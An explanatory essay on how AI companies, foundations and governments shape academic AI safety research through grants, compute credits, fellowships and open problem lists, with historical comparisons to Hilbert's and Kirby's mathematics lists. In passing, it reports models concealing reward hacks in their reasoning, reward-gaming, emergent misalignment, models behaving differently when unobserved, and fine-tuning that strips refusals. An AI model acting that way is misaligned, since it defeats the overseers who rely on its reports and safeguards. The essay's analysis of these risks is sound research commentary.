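# How Companies Use Sponsored Research and Open Problem Lists to Direct Academic Work on AI Safety

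## Why would anyone need to direct academic attention in AI safety?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, failure, or the pursuit of goals its builders never intended. Its best-known branch is alignment research. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, describes alignment research in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as work on AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Those companies, along with foundations and governments, also try to influence what university researchers work on by funding research and publishing lists of problems they would like solved.

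Some safety questions suit universities. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, hold a grant to apply the economics of incentives and information to AI. For example, they want to know how a system's behaviour adapts to its user over time, and what changes when its designers choose what it remembers. Theorists can do much of this work without a company's models.

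Other questions are much harder to study from outside the company. Google studied what happens when training puts pressure on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how staff went back to a small training run, not part of any production model, and looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The model did not mention about 11.2% of its hacks at the start of the run and about 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention its hacks at about the same rate. A university group could do a similar study on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), but only Google has the records of its own training.

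Companies hold most of the resources that AI safety research requires. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, report that industry produced 90% of notable new AI models in 2024, and that in 2021 Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind unit alone, as much as the US federal government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or chains of thought, and developers decide what they get. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but it still makes independent study harder.

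OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* proposes a division of labour in which companies do the work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, while outsiders do conceptual and theoretical work, where companies have no particular advantage. This seems sensible, but companies partly set the boundary themselves, since a developer that opens its models to outsiders lets them study new questions. A developer therefore influences what academics can study even before it funds any research.

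### How academics choose what to study

Academics may pass over an important question even when they have the access they need to study it, because of what a career in science rewards.

Researchers need publications to get and keep a post, and working on an unfamiliar topic is risky. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster and Rzhetsky (2013) measured this risk in biomedicine and chemistry by comparing papers that explored new chemical relationships with papers that studied known ones further. Other scientists were more likely to ignore the riskier papers, but also more likely to give them a great deal of attention. The riskier papers did better on average, but not by enough to make up for the chance of getting nothing. A researcher who faces a tenure decision in four years may therefore reasonably avoid an unfamiliar topic.

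Supervisors also have to think about their students. *On choosing meaningful research projects in the natural sciences* (2017) describes groups that thrive by repeating an established process with a new twist. Their papers come out, their students graduate on time, and cautious funding agencies approve. The essay also criticizes "tool driven research", in which the available facilities and the money that comes with them determine which projects are chosen. In AI, the nearest equivalent of such facilities is probably the model or dataset that a group already has set up.

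O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, points out that a scientist with a safe, successful project can train students to continue it, and those students can train their own, whereas a brilliant but risky project is hard to pass on. Conventional research groups may therefore multiply even if individual scientists are bold.

Researchers also lose time, skill and reputation when they move to a new topic, and these losses start early. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) examined 171,347 doctoral applications to one large American university. With grades and other qualifications held constant, the average applicant who changed field had a 5.3% lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage points against a base rate of 15%. That penalty is small, about the same as the effect of a slightly lower grade average. The penalty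 after enrolling looks more serious. At any given time, the average switcher was graduating at a rate 10.7% lower, with no gain in publications or citations to make up for it. These are correlations from a single university, and people who change field may differ in ways that the data do not capture. Having a recommender from the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty, although that estimate was not statistically significant on the main measure. If it holds, introductions to people in the new field may matter to a newcomer as much as money does.

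The best comparison for established scientists comes from machine learning itself. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 researchers through the rise of deep learning, which took off after the neural network AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more, but their papers had less impact after the shift. Those with past successes or an established team adapted more slowly. Bao and colleagues also cite evidence that grant panels score novel proposals lower and accept new approaches later than conferences do. Sponsors who hope to recruit the most eminent researchers to a new question are therefore approaching the people who have the most to lose by switching.

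Machine learning changed course after AlexNet succeeded publicly on a test that the whole field recognised. It is hard to see what the equivalent demonstration would be for many safety questions, because they concern systems that nobody has built yet. A sceptic might conclude from machine learning's history that good questions attract researchers without anyone's help, but these safety questions may not.

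*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) shows how a question can stay neglected inside AI safety even when researchers agree that it matters. It reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviews with 17, about studies with human subjects, such as experiments on whether people come to depend emotionally on a chatbot. Across the disciplines compared, respondents valued such studies more than they carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time 2.6 as an obstacle and lack of funding 2.3. One interviewee had a fully developed $300,000 proposal and lost the grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Several described advisers or institutions that discouraged the work or saw no value in it.

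Worries about careers and publication scored only about 1, which fits poorly with the usual account of academic incentives. Perhaps the score for time includes some of these worries. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large human studies but wanted to return to benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring models, because they would yield a result in a few months. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and the people who agreed to an interview probably already liked human research. Some respondents also had good reasons to avoid it. They thought existing experiments were badly controlled, and companies update their models too often for slow studies to keep up, so the topic may be unpopular partly because it is difficult to study well.

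People who publish problem lists often call a question "underexplored", meaning that it gets less work than its importance and tractability would justify. Somebody has to judge whether that is true. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies the word in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* to the question of when a model's written reasoning can be taken at face value, but offers no measurement in support.

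*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rate two statements from 1 to 5 for each of 105 technical research areas. The first was that solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score out of 25. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, scored 19.7.

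The method has some weaknesses. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, and the top-ranked area's position is based on three or four ratings. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mostly people who had written prominent papers in each area and encouraged them to rate only what they knew, so many were in effect rating their own subject. The two-year horizon counts against slow theoretical work. The score also doesn't account for how many people already work on an area, so it can't show which promising topics are neglected.

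### What sponsors can do about it

In sponsored research, an organisation provides money, computing, model access or stipends for work done by people outside its staff. How much control the sponsor has depends on the form of support.

An unrestricted gift leaves the recipient free to choose the project. The sponsor influences the work by choosing the recipient, who may also hope for another gift. A fellowship supports a person, often a student, and the sponsor usually has some say over the person or the theme. For example, the company Mace AI is paying for one doctoral student in a University of Virginia lab to work on interpretability and safety, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*. Credits are prepaid use of the sponsor's own service, so they determine which tool researchers use, even when researchers choose the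 question. For a grant under a call, the sponsor publishes a request for proposals on named topics, then selects from the projects researchers submit. A contract gives the sponsor the most control. The sponsor specifies the work and the delivery dates, and may reserve a right to see results before publication.

Actual programmes do not always follow this order. A fellowship with set priorities may steer its holder more than a loosely worded grant would. OpenAI's safety fellowship, for example, has priority areas that include "agentic oversight", according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). A sponsor can also deliberately give up control by paying into a pooled fund from which another body makes the awards. The funding is at arm's length if the sponsor has no say in which projects win or what they publish. OpenAI describes its $7.5 million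 contribution to the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI created, in roughly this way.

An open problem list is a published document that names unsolved questions and invites others to work on them. Some lists come without any support for that work. Anthropic compiled its list by asking members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought important, and it tells readers that it is not offering research support. Many of the entries are directions in which the company would like to see progress but lacks the capacity to invest. A list without support may show researchers what developers would use, or help a student persuade a doubtful adviser, but it does not reduce the switching cost.

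Other lists come with funding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests directions for research on open-weight models and offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to people who pursue these directions or propose their own. The credits can cover part of the cost of moving into this research.

### What counts as an effect

Suppose a company names the oversight of AI agents as a priority, and two years later twice as many academic papers on it appear. The call may have worked by drawing in economists or psychologists who had never worked on AI safety. Or safety researchers may have moved from other safety topics, in which case the field is better off only if their work is more valuable there. Or groups already doing suitable work may have just rewritten their abstracts to fit the call.

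Researchers can easily relabel their work, and their motives are not always cynical. Bo and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student whose adviser was interested only in conventional AI progress. The student planned to include the questions that seemed important "while on the surface making it still look like" an ordinary AI thesis. Researchers seeking grants can likewise present ordinary machine learning as safety work, so counting papers or applicants will not distinguish relabelled projects from real safety research.

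The effect of a grant or problem list depends on what the researchers would have worked on without it. For example, a lab might set aside $100,000 of its own money for a project on monitoring agents, then win a company grant for the same amount. The sponsor can point to the resulting paper, but the lab would have written it anyway. The grant's effect is whatever the lab does with the $100,000 it saved, which could be more safety research or the purchase of unrelated equipment. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so anyone who claims an effect needs a comparison group, such as similar researchers who applied and narrowly missed funding.

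If grants and problem lists do influence what researchers work on, companies may use them to promote topics that benefit the company. In *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab is unusually frank about wanting to redirect research. The company complains that AI research has treated real-time interaction between people and models as secondary, writes "We aim to change that", and offers grants of $100,000. The topic may well deserve more attention, and one of the suggested directions is safety. But the company had recently released a preview of its own interaction models, so it stands to benefit from other people's work on the topic.

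Agenda capture occurs when a whole field's choice of questions follows its sponsors' interests. Unlike biased results, it can happen even if every study is honest. An interviewee in the study by Bo and colleagues worried that companies have a business interest in making their models look extremely robust. An independent team could check robustness results by rerunning the tests, but that would not reveal the studies nobody ran. Chesterman and Loy point to such a gap, writing that corporate AI research favours work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, over problems that show up in use, such as bias.

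A sponsor's interest and the public's often coincide, so company backing alone doesn't make a research question suspect. Anthropic built its list around what research AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe. That is a reasonable test, because developers would have to put the findings into practice. But it is less likely to turn up research that would mainly be useful to a regulator, a court or a company's critics. It therefore matters whether grants and problem lists change what academics study and, if they do, whose questions get the extra work.

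## What do open problem lists ask for, and how are they meant to attract researchers?

Open problem lists are meant to change what researchers work on by describing questions well enough that strangers can take them up. Mathematicians have written such lists for more than a century, and their experience is a good guide to what a list can achieve.

### Lists in mathematics

In 1900 David Hilbert, one of the most respected mathematicians of his generation, was preparing a speech for the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. According to the historian Jeremy Gray, his friend Hermann Minkowski urged him to describe the problems mathematicians should turn to next, because people might still be talking about such a speech decades later. Hilbert presented ten problems in the speech and published 23.

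The speech drew little attention. About 250 people attended the congress, where 1,000 had been expected, according to the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026), and Hilbert spoke in the section on bibliography and history. Grattan-Guinness (2000), in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, quotes a participant who called the discussion afterwards "rather desultory". The problems became famous over the next few decades. Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's, later wrote that solving one admitted a mathematician to the "honors class".

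Some of Hilbert's entries are exact questions, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the pattern of the prime numbers. Others barely count as problems. The 23rd calls for further development of the calculus of variations, which looks for the curve or function that minimizes or maximizes some quantity. In a passage reproduced in *Hilbert's problems*, he explained that he had otherwise kept to definite problems because those attract people most, but wanted to close with a whole field that he thought deserved more appreciation, which someone writing a list today would call underexplored.

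Grattan-Guinness asks why Hilbert did not urge the same for every branch of mathematics. He answers that another problem on the list had recently drawn Hilbert to this one. He also notes that Hilbert had trouble reading Italian, and that the list largely misses the achievements of the Italian geometers. It leaves out electromagnetism too, although a colleague at Hilbert's university had just surveyed the subject. Anyone's reading has limits like these, but someone who takes up a problem from a list can't easily see what its author didn't know.

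Mathematicians worked on Hilbert's problems and honoured the people who solved them. The proceedings of a 1974 symposium on the mathematics that grew out of the problems run to 600 pages. But the traditional claim that the list steered twentieth-century mathematics is doubtful. Davis (2000), in *The Sayings of the Fathers*, quotes two eminent mathematicians who rejected it. Michael Atiyah thought that Hilbert's own research had much more influence than his problems, and Vladimir Arnold thought the same of the work of Henri Poincaré and Weyl. Hilbert apparently didn't push the list very hard himself, since a Mathematical Association of America review of Gray's book mentions his restraint in suggesting the problems to his students.

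The calculus of variations developed a great deal after 1900, and Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* gives Hilbert's challenge part of the credit. It is hard to know how much it deserves, because Hilbert was also working on related questions and taught at Göttingen, then the world's leading mathematics department. The influence of an AI company's list is hard to measure for a similar reason, since the company's own papers and job openings attract researchers to the same topics.

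The problem lists of the American mathematician Rob Kirby provide better evidence, at least about careers. Kirby works in low-dimensional topology, the study of deformable shapes. As a graduate student in 1963, he heard John Milnor present seven important open problems at a conference, and six years later he proved most of one of them. His university promoted him straight to full professor and doubled his salary, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology*. In 1978 Kirby published a list of about 80 problems, collected mostly by phone, by letter and in conversation, and in 1997 he published another of 415. Mathematicians still mention in recommendation letters that a candidate has solved a Kirby problem. Arunima Ray, now a group leader at a Max Planck institute, was given a copy of the 1997 list by her adviser soon after she passed her qualifying exams.

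These recollections come from people who did well in the field. They show that the lists carried prestige and reached students, but not that the lists changed the direction of topology. Michael Freedman, William Thurston and Simon Donaldson soon introduced ideas, in 1981 and 1982, that left Kirby's first list nearly outdated, and nobody in Quanta's account credits the list with those ideas. When topologists met in 2023 to write a third list, most of the problems on the first two remained unsolved, and many had gone out of fashion.

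That meeting took place at the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM), where writing problem lists is routine. On the Monday afternoon of each workshop, participants spend about three hours proposing and discussing problems while a scribe writes down careful versions. The resulting lists have between eight and 48 problems, according to AIM's *The Importance of a Problem List* (2026). At most workshops, participants then split into groups of four to six and start on some of the problems that week. The topologists instead spent the week on the list itself, which has close to 400 problems and came out as a book in 2026. Kirby had been "pretty much the final arbiter" of his first list. The new list has 14 editors, so one person's tastes should matter less, although the organisers still chose whom to invite.

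### What a list can do for a researcher

A list makes it easier to enter a field. Newcomers have to find out which questions are still open, which of those are within reach, and what experts would accept as an answer. Usually an adviser tells them. Kirby thinks lists are valuable to people who "don't necessarily want to do what their adviser tells them to do", and the contributors to his own lists wrote up background for early-career mathematicians. Topologists need little equipment, but in machine learning even a well-written problem may be out of reach for a group that can't afford the computing.

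Lists also make topics respectable. Maggie Miller, one of the editors of the new topology list, says that mathematicians find some subfields prestigious while "nobody cares" about others. A hiring committee member who cannot follow a candidate's proof can still recognise that it settles a Kirby problem. This works only if the people behind the list have standing, as Hilbert did. Anthropic and OpenAI have some standing in AI safety because they might use the results, and probably also because they hire.

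A shared list lets researchers who have never met work on the same questions, compare results, and learn from each other's failed approaches. The organisers of the new topology list credit Kirby's lists with unifying diverse ideas in this way. The drawback is that researchers may all crowd onto the listed questions, including any that are poorly chosen.

A list by well-known people also gives researchers something to cite when they have to persuade reviewers that an unfamiliar topic matters. Topologists who solve a problem from Kirby's list usually say so in their papers. But researchers can easily cite a list that didn't influence their work, so citation counts will tend to exaggerate a list's influence.

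Open problem lists help AI safety most by splitting vague worries into tasks. The new topology list has nearly a thousand subproblems, questions and conjectures under its roughly 400 main entries, and a doctoral student can plan a year around one of them, but safety worries seldom start out that well defined.

### Turning a worry into a problem

Some worries are too general for a student to begin work on. For example, the worry that people will be unable to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves doesn't include a specific system, a task or a result that would count as progress.

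Anthropic's list of research directions includes "weak-to-strong generalization", which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 as a workable version of the problem of supervising advanced AI. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and a strong model stands in for the system that is hard to supervise. The weak model labels a set of tasks and makes some mistakes. The experimenters train one copy of the strong model on those flawed labels and another on the correct answers, to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Then they test all three models on questions whose answers they have held back.

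Suppose the weak model gets 60% right, the strong model with correct answers gets 90%, and the strong model with flawed labels gets 75%. The share of the gap that the strong model has recovered is

(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

The share of the gap recovered would be about zero if the stronger model merely copied its supervisor's mistakes, and one if the bad labels did no harm. A new training method could then count as successful if it recovers at least 80% of the gap, without access to the correct answers, on kinds of task that its inventors did not use while developing it. Burns and colleagues used a GPT-2-level model to supervise GPT-4, but a university group can try this with two open-weight models of different sizes.

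The experimenters can score the rewritten problem only because they have the answers, while the original worry is about cases where nobody does. Burns and colleagues also acknowledged that future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. A method could therefore pass the test but fail on the original problem. Anthropic suggests another version, in which researchers train a model only on easy tasks that people can label reliably and then test it on hard ones. This avoids the bad labels, but the experimenters still need answers to the hard tasks.

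A research group that adopts either problem will work to raise the score. A newcomer may never find out what the score leaves out unless the list includes that information.

### The AI safety lists

The first widely read list came from people who wanted the AI profession to take AI safety seriously. In 2015 the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It accompanied an open letter that thousands of people signed, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tegmark co-founded. The document is more of a survey than a list of exercises, and covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. It divides the computer science work into verification (did we build the system right?), validity (did we build the right system?), security and control. Much of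 the document concerns near-term matters such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, so a researcher could agree with most of it without holding any view about superhuman machines.

A few months later, in July 2015, the institute awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Russell was among the recipients. Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million, and the awards also included a contribution from the foundation Open Philanthropy. This was an early case in AI safety of a published agenda backed by grants, and it is hard to separate the effect of the agenda from the effect of the funding.

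*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, was written for machine learning researchers and resembles a set of exercises. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper describes five problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems, and uses a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid doing so. It might also cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, which is an example of reward hacking. Google was still measuring reward hacking in its own models in 2026. The other three problems are supervising a system when feedback is expensive, letting it explore safely, and keeping it reliable in conditions unlike its training. For each problem, the paper proposes experiments that a group could start on with the methods of the time.

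An open problem list can depend a great deal on who it is written for. Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021. In a later post that he co-wrote, Hendrycks explains that they wrote the paper for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). The post covers many of the same research areas but gives existential risk as the reason for working on them.

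The post also rates each area from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness, or keeping a model reliable when someone is trying to fool it, gets one dot for neglectedness because many researchers already work on it. Getting models to avoid gaining more power than they need gets three, since only "a handful of people" were working on it at the time. Automated moral philosophy, which nobody was working on, also gets three for neglectedness, but one for tractability. Hendrycks and his co-author give little evidence for these ratings beyond their own knowledge of who was working on what. But they rate neglectedness separately from importance, which the expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues did not, and they print objections to most of the areas, so readers can at least see what the ratings are based on.

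It is uncomfortable to recruit people to a problem while saying little about your main reason for choosing it. A defender of the 2021 paper could answer that scientists rarely need to share a motive. That seems right for robustness, since a robust model is worth having whatever one thinks about extinction, but it is less convincing for problems where the motive determines what counts as a solution. Someone who studies honesty in models to make a better search assistant may be satisfied when the model stops making false statements in ordinary use, while someone worried about strategic deception needs to know what the model does when it could gain by lying. Hendrycks and his co-author record the objection that work on honesty relied on contrived situations that goaded models into lying, so even people worried about strategic deception found the realistic case hard to study.

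Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that they often meet people who already want to reduce catastrophic risk but can't tell which technical work would help today, so their list spends little time on persuasion. It introduces most topics with a question, such as how to measure how aligned a system is, or whether a developer can detect when a model is "behaving 'weirdly'". The topics include monitoring a model's outputs and internal activity, supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, resisting misuse, and removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The researchers call the list a "tasting menu". Like Monday afternoon at an AIM workshop, it collects suggestions from individuals, but these contributors all worked for the same company and weren't going to spend the rest of the week working on the problems with newcomers.

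Since 2024, large groups of authors from universities, non-profits and companies have written lists as long as a short book. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) wrote a similar list for the technical side of AI governance, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote one for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a model. Like the new topology list, these papers have a stronger claim to represent a field than one company's blog post does, and they are useful references to cite. They are less helpful to a newcomer deciding where to start than Neel Nanda's 2022 list for beginners in interpretability, which grades 200 problems by difficulty.

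All these authors assumed that human researchers would do the work. Since the middle of 2026, that is no longer a safe assumption.

### When AI systems can solve the problems

Mathematics changed first because its problems are stated exactly. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems, offered $1 million for solving each, and had experts write them up so precisely that nobody could argue about what counts as a solution. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published results that its Astra model had produced on ten old problems for $2,000. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September a newer internal model had resolved one of the Clay problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing questions.

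The company released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), it withdrew three of them the next day because one contained a single wrong sign and the other two depended on it. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Hilbert's list occupied mathematicians for more than a century, but a model can now attempt many times as many problems as his list contained in a few weeks.

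People cannot read proofs as fast as AI systems produce them. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to a June 2026 Scientific American article about First Proof, a project that has mathematicians grade AI systems' answers to research problems. One member of its team called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". Harvard FAS reports that some answers in the project's first round, which had no formal grading, were nearly impossible to vet. By June, journal editors were complaining about plausible AI-generated proofs with errors that are hard to find, according to a New York Times report that Currier (2026) quotes. The mathematician Terence Tao warns of proof overload in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and what research should aim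 for.

On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to fund workshops, conferences and other activities in which mathematicians assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. The foundation will choose which proposals to fund. OpenAI has pledged $5 million. Anthropic's share is also $5 million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and includes computing and access to its Claude models as well as cash. Recipients can use both companies' AI tools.

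The programme is a pooled fund, and an experienced foundation manages the awards, which keeps the companies at some distance from the choice of projects. Even so, the companies created the need that the fund serves. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the Association for Human Mathematics told Euronews, in *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). If leading mathematicians spend the next few years working through what the models produce, OpenAI and Anthropic will have influenced the direction of mathematics without publishing a list of open problems. When OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, they tried to keep their distance by instead setting up an independent group, AGMAI, which takes no payment and offers advice to any AI company.

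Part of the shortage may not last. A computer can check a proof line by line once someone has translated it into a formal language such as Lean, and AI systems have become good at the translation. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Quanta reports that about a third of OpenAI's October results came with formal proofs, while 凤凰网 gives 42% of the main results. That share will probably rise. A formal check establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and to understand the proof well enough to use its ideas elsewhere.

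Very few of the listed safety problems can be checked by proof, and hardly any of those on Anthropic's list can. Some theoretical work would produce proofs, such as Bergemann and Morris's ongoing study of incentives, but even a correct theorem about an idealised agent does not show whether real models resemble that agent.

Progress on more of the problems can be scored, including weak-to-strong generalization and detecting when a model is writing insecure code. AI systems could already do this kind of work in bulk, and a sponsor might get more from funding a well-designed test and some computing than from funding another fellowship. But an AI system told to raise a score may find ways to do so without solving the intended problem. Anthropic describes this problem in model training, using the example of a student who learns to write answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct.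 It applies equally to a model working through a list of safety problems.

For some problems, researchers can show that a solution fails but not that it works. One successful attack shows that a defence has failed, but a defence that has survived many attacks may still fail against a new one. Likewise, a model that behaves well in every test may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic's authors ask what would make a developer comfortable releasing such a model widely, but they don't offer a test for success. They describe the questions involved as "extremely subtle" and often "vague or ill-defined", although a developer's decision to release a model might depend on the answers.

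## How do AI companies pay for academic safety research?

AI companies provide much of their support for academic safety researchers in kind, such as credits for the company's own service or time on its hardware. Companies also pay stipends to individual researchers, and some contribute cash to joint funds. Each form of support makes some kinds of research cheaper than others, so a company can influence what academics study without rejecting any topics.

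### Credits for a company's own service

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service lets customers fine-tune open-weight models, or train them further on new data. In its announcement *Tinker*, the company offered research grants starting at $5,000, and $250 in credits for each student in a class that uses the service. A class of 40 would get $10,000 in credits, and the company would benefit from having more people who know how to use its product.

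The company's August 2026 safety grants are worth up to $50,000 each. It had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and many of its suggested research directions concern the risks that arise when anyone can download and modify a model.

Tamper resistance is one of these directions. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and even harmless further training may weaken them. Thinking Machines Lab would like safeguards that survive both, and suggests testing them against kinds of attack that their designers did not train on. It also wants classifiers that can remove hazardous material from training data without discarding much ordinary science. Researchers could test such a classifier by fine-tuning a model on the data that passed and seeing which dangerous abilities it still learned.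 In a cybersecurity project, researchers would fine-tune a model on defensive skills, such as finding and patching flaws, then measure how much the training also helped attackers.

Other suggestions are less specific to open models. The company asks when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It also asks whether early signs can predict reward hacking before it becomes severe.

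Researchers would pursue most of these questions by fine-tuning models, which is what Tinker is for. Fine-tuning is the right tool for studying how safeguards can be removed from an open model, because an attacker would probably use it, so the match with the company's product doesn't necessarily distort the research. The company also says negative or impossibility results would help, although a proof that no safeguard survives tampering would be awkward for a firm that releases open models.

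Credits mainly help groups that already fine-tune models. Researchers can't use credits to pay a doctoral student's salary or the participants in an experiment.

The timetable favours the same groups. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants*, applicants had to send a one-page summary by 25 September, a month after the announcement, and the company would review proposals within a week. One selection criterion is whether the team is likely to succeed with its plan and resources. A psychologist who had never trained a model would struggle to plan a convincing project in a month, while a machine learning group could submit one it was already planning. In that case, the grant may speed up the group's work without changing its direction.

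### What the company asks for in return

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) allows adults to apply with or without a university affiliation. The main exclusions are the company's own staff and their families, people in embargoed countries, and government employees outside accredited academic institutions, which would rule out a researcher at UK AISI. The company selects the winners at its sole discretion.

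Grantees own their papers and datasets, and the company encourages them to publish under an open licence. But they must send the company a copy of anything that uses its materials or mentions it, and wait for written approval before publishing. The terms set no deadline for an answer and don't limit the grounds for refusing. Research done on Tinker would presumably count as using the company's materials. Journals usually expect authors to name their funders, and grantees need approval for that too, including the wording. Read literally, the terms give the company a veto over almost every paper it supports.

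A grantee who finds that Inkling's safeguards are easy to remove has to show the result to Inkling's maker and wait for permission to publish. The company may have meant only to protect its trade secrets and its name, and it may approve everything it receives. A university can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides these terms, but a student who applies alone probably can't.

Thinking Machines Lab also gets a permanent licence to use the work for any legal purpose, including training its models and improving its products. The grantee gives up little by licensing published papers this way, because the standard open licence already lets anyone use them commercially if they give credit. The licence matters more for code and data that the grantee never publishes.

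A professor may find it hard to accept $50,000 in free credits because the university may object to the terms. Universities usually add a charge to grants to cover buildings and administration. The company won't pay this charge, so the university must waive it, find the money elsewhere or decline the grant. Grantees must also cover the company's costs if their work leads to a legal claim against it, while the company limits its own liability to $100.

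### Nvidia's computing pledge

In October 2026, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, made a far larger offer, pledging $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that the pledge consists entirely of computing, valued at $50 million a year, which data-centre companies in Nvidia's partner network will supply from within Britain. Nvidia had not yet chosen the suppliers or agreed terms with them. Because the $250 million is the value placed on computing that runs on Nvidia's own chips, the pledge may cost the company much less.

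Most of the computing NVIDIA pledged is for the wider research community, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026). A share goes to Imperial College London, for safety engineering and robotics, and to two university-led labs. BOLD, led by Oxford, develops ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work alongside people. SOFAIR, led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI systems and ways to make AI more accessible. When Carrillo (2026) covered the pledge for Imperial's student newspaper in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, the college had not said which projects or departments would benefit.

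It is hard to tell how much of this will be safety research. Going by those descriptions, BOLD and SOFAIR are mainly meant to build better AI. Nvidia says the computing is only for work on the safety and security of agents, so somebody will have to decide which projects qualify. A lab could easily relabel ordinary work on agents as safety research.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, justified the pledge by saying that capability and safety must advance together and that Britain has strong scientific expertise. Outside analysts saw commercial motives as well. In *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026), Chris Beauchamp of the trading firm IG says that the pledge "helps to build goodwill with governments", though he also thinks it demonstrates a commitment to safety. Nvidia announced plans to buy minority stakes in five British startups alongside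 the pledge. Dina notes that Nvidia's rival AMD had promised Britain up to £2 billion in June, when Nvidia promised nothing.

A more specific worry is that the research will use two of Nvidia's own products for AI agents: a software environment called OpenShell and a reference design called Sentry. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Koopman that people who work mainly with one vendor's tools "may produce benchmarks that reflect that stack". For example, a test of whether an agent can break out of OpenShell would be useful to everyone who runs agents there, and Nvidia could fix any weaknesses it revealed. But if other researchers adopted the test as a general measure of agent safety, developers who use different software would be scored on how well they handle problems in Nvidia's software.

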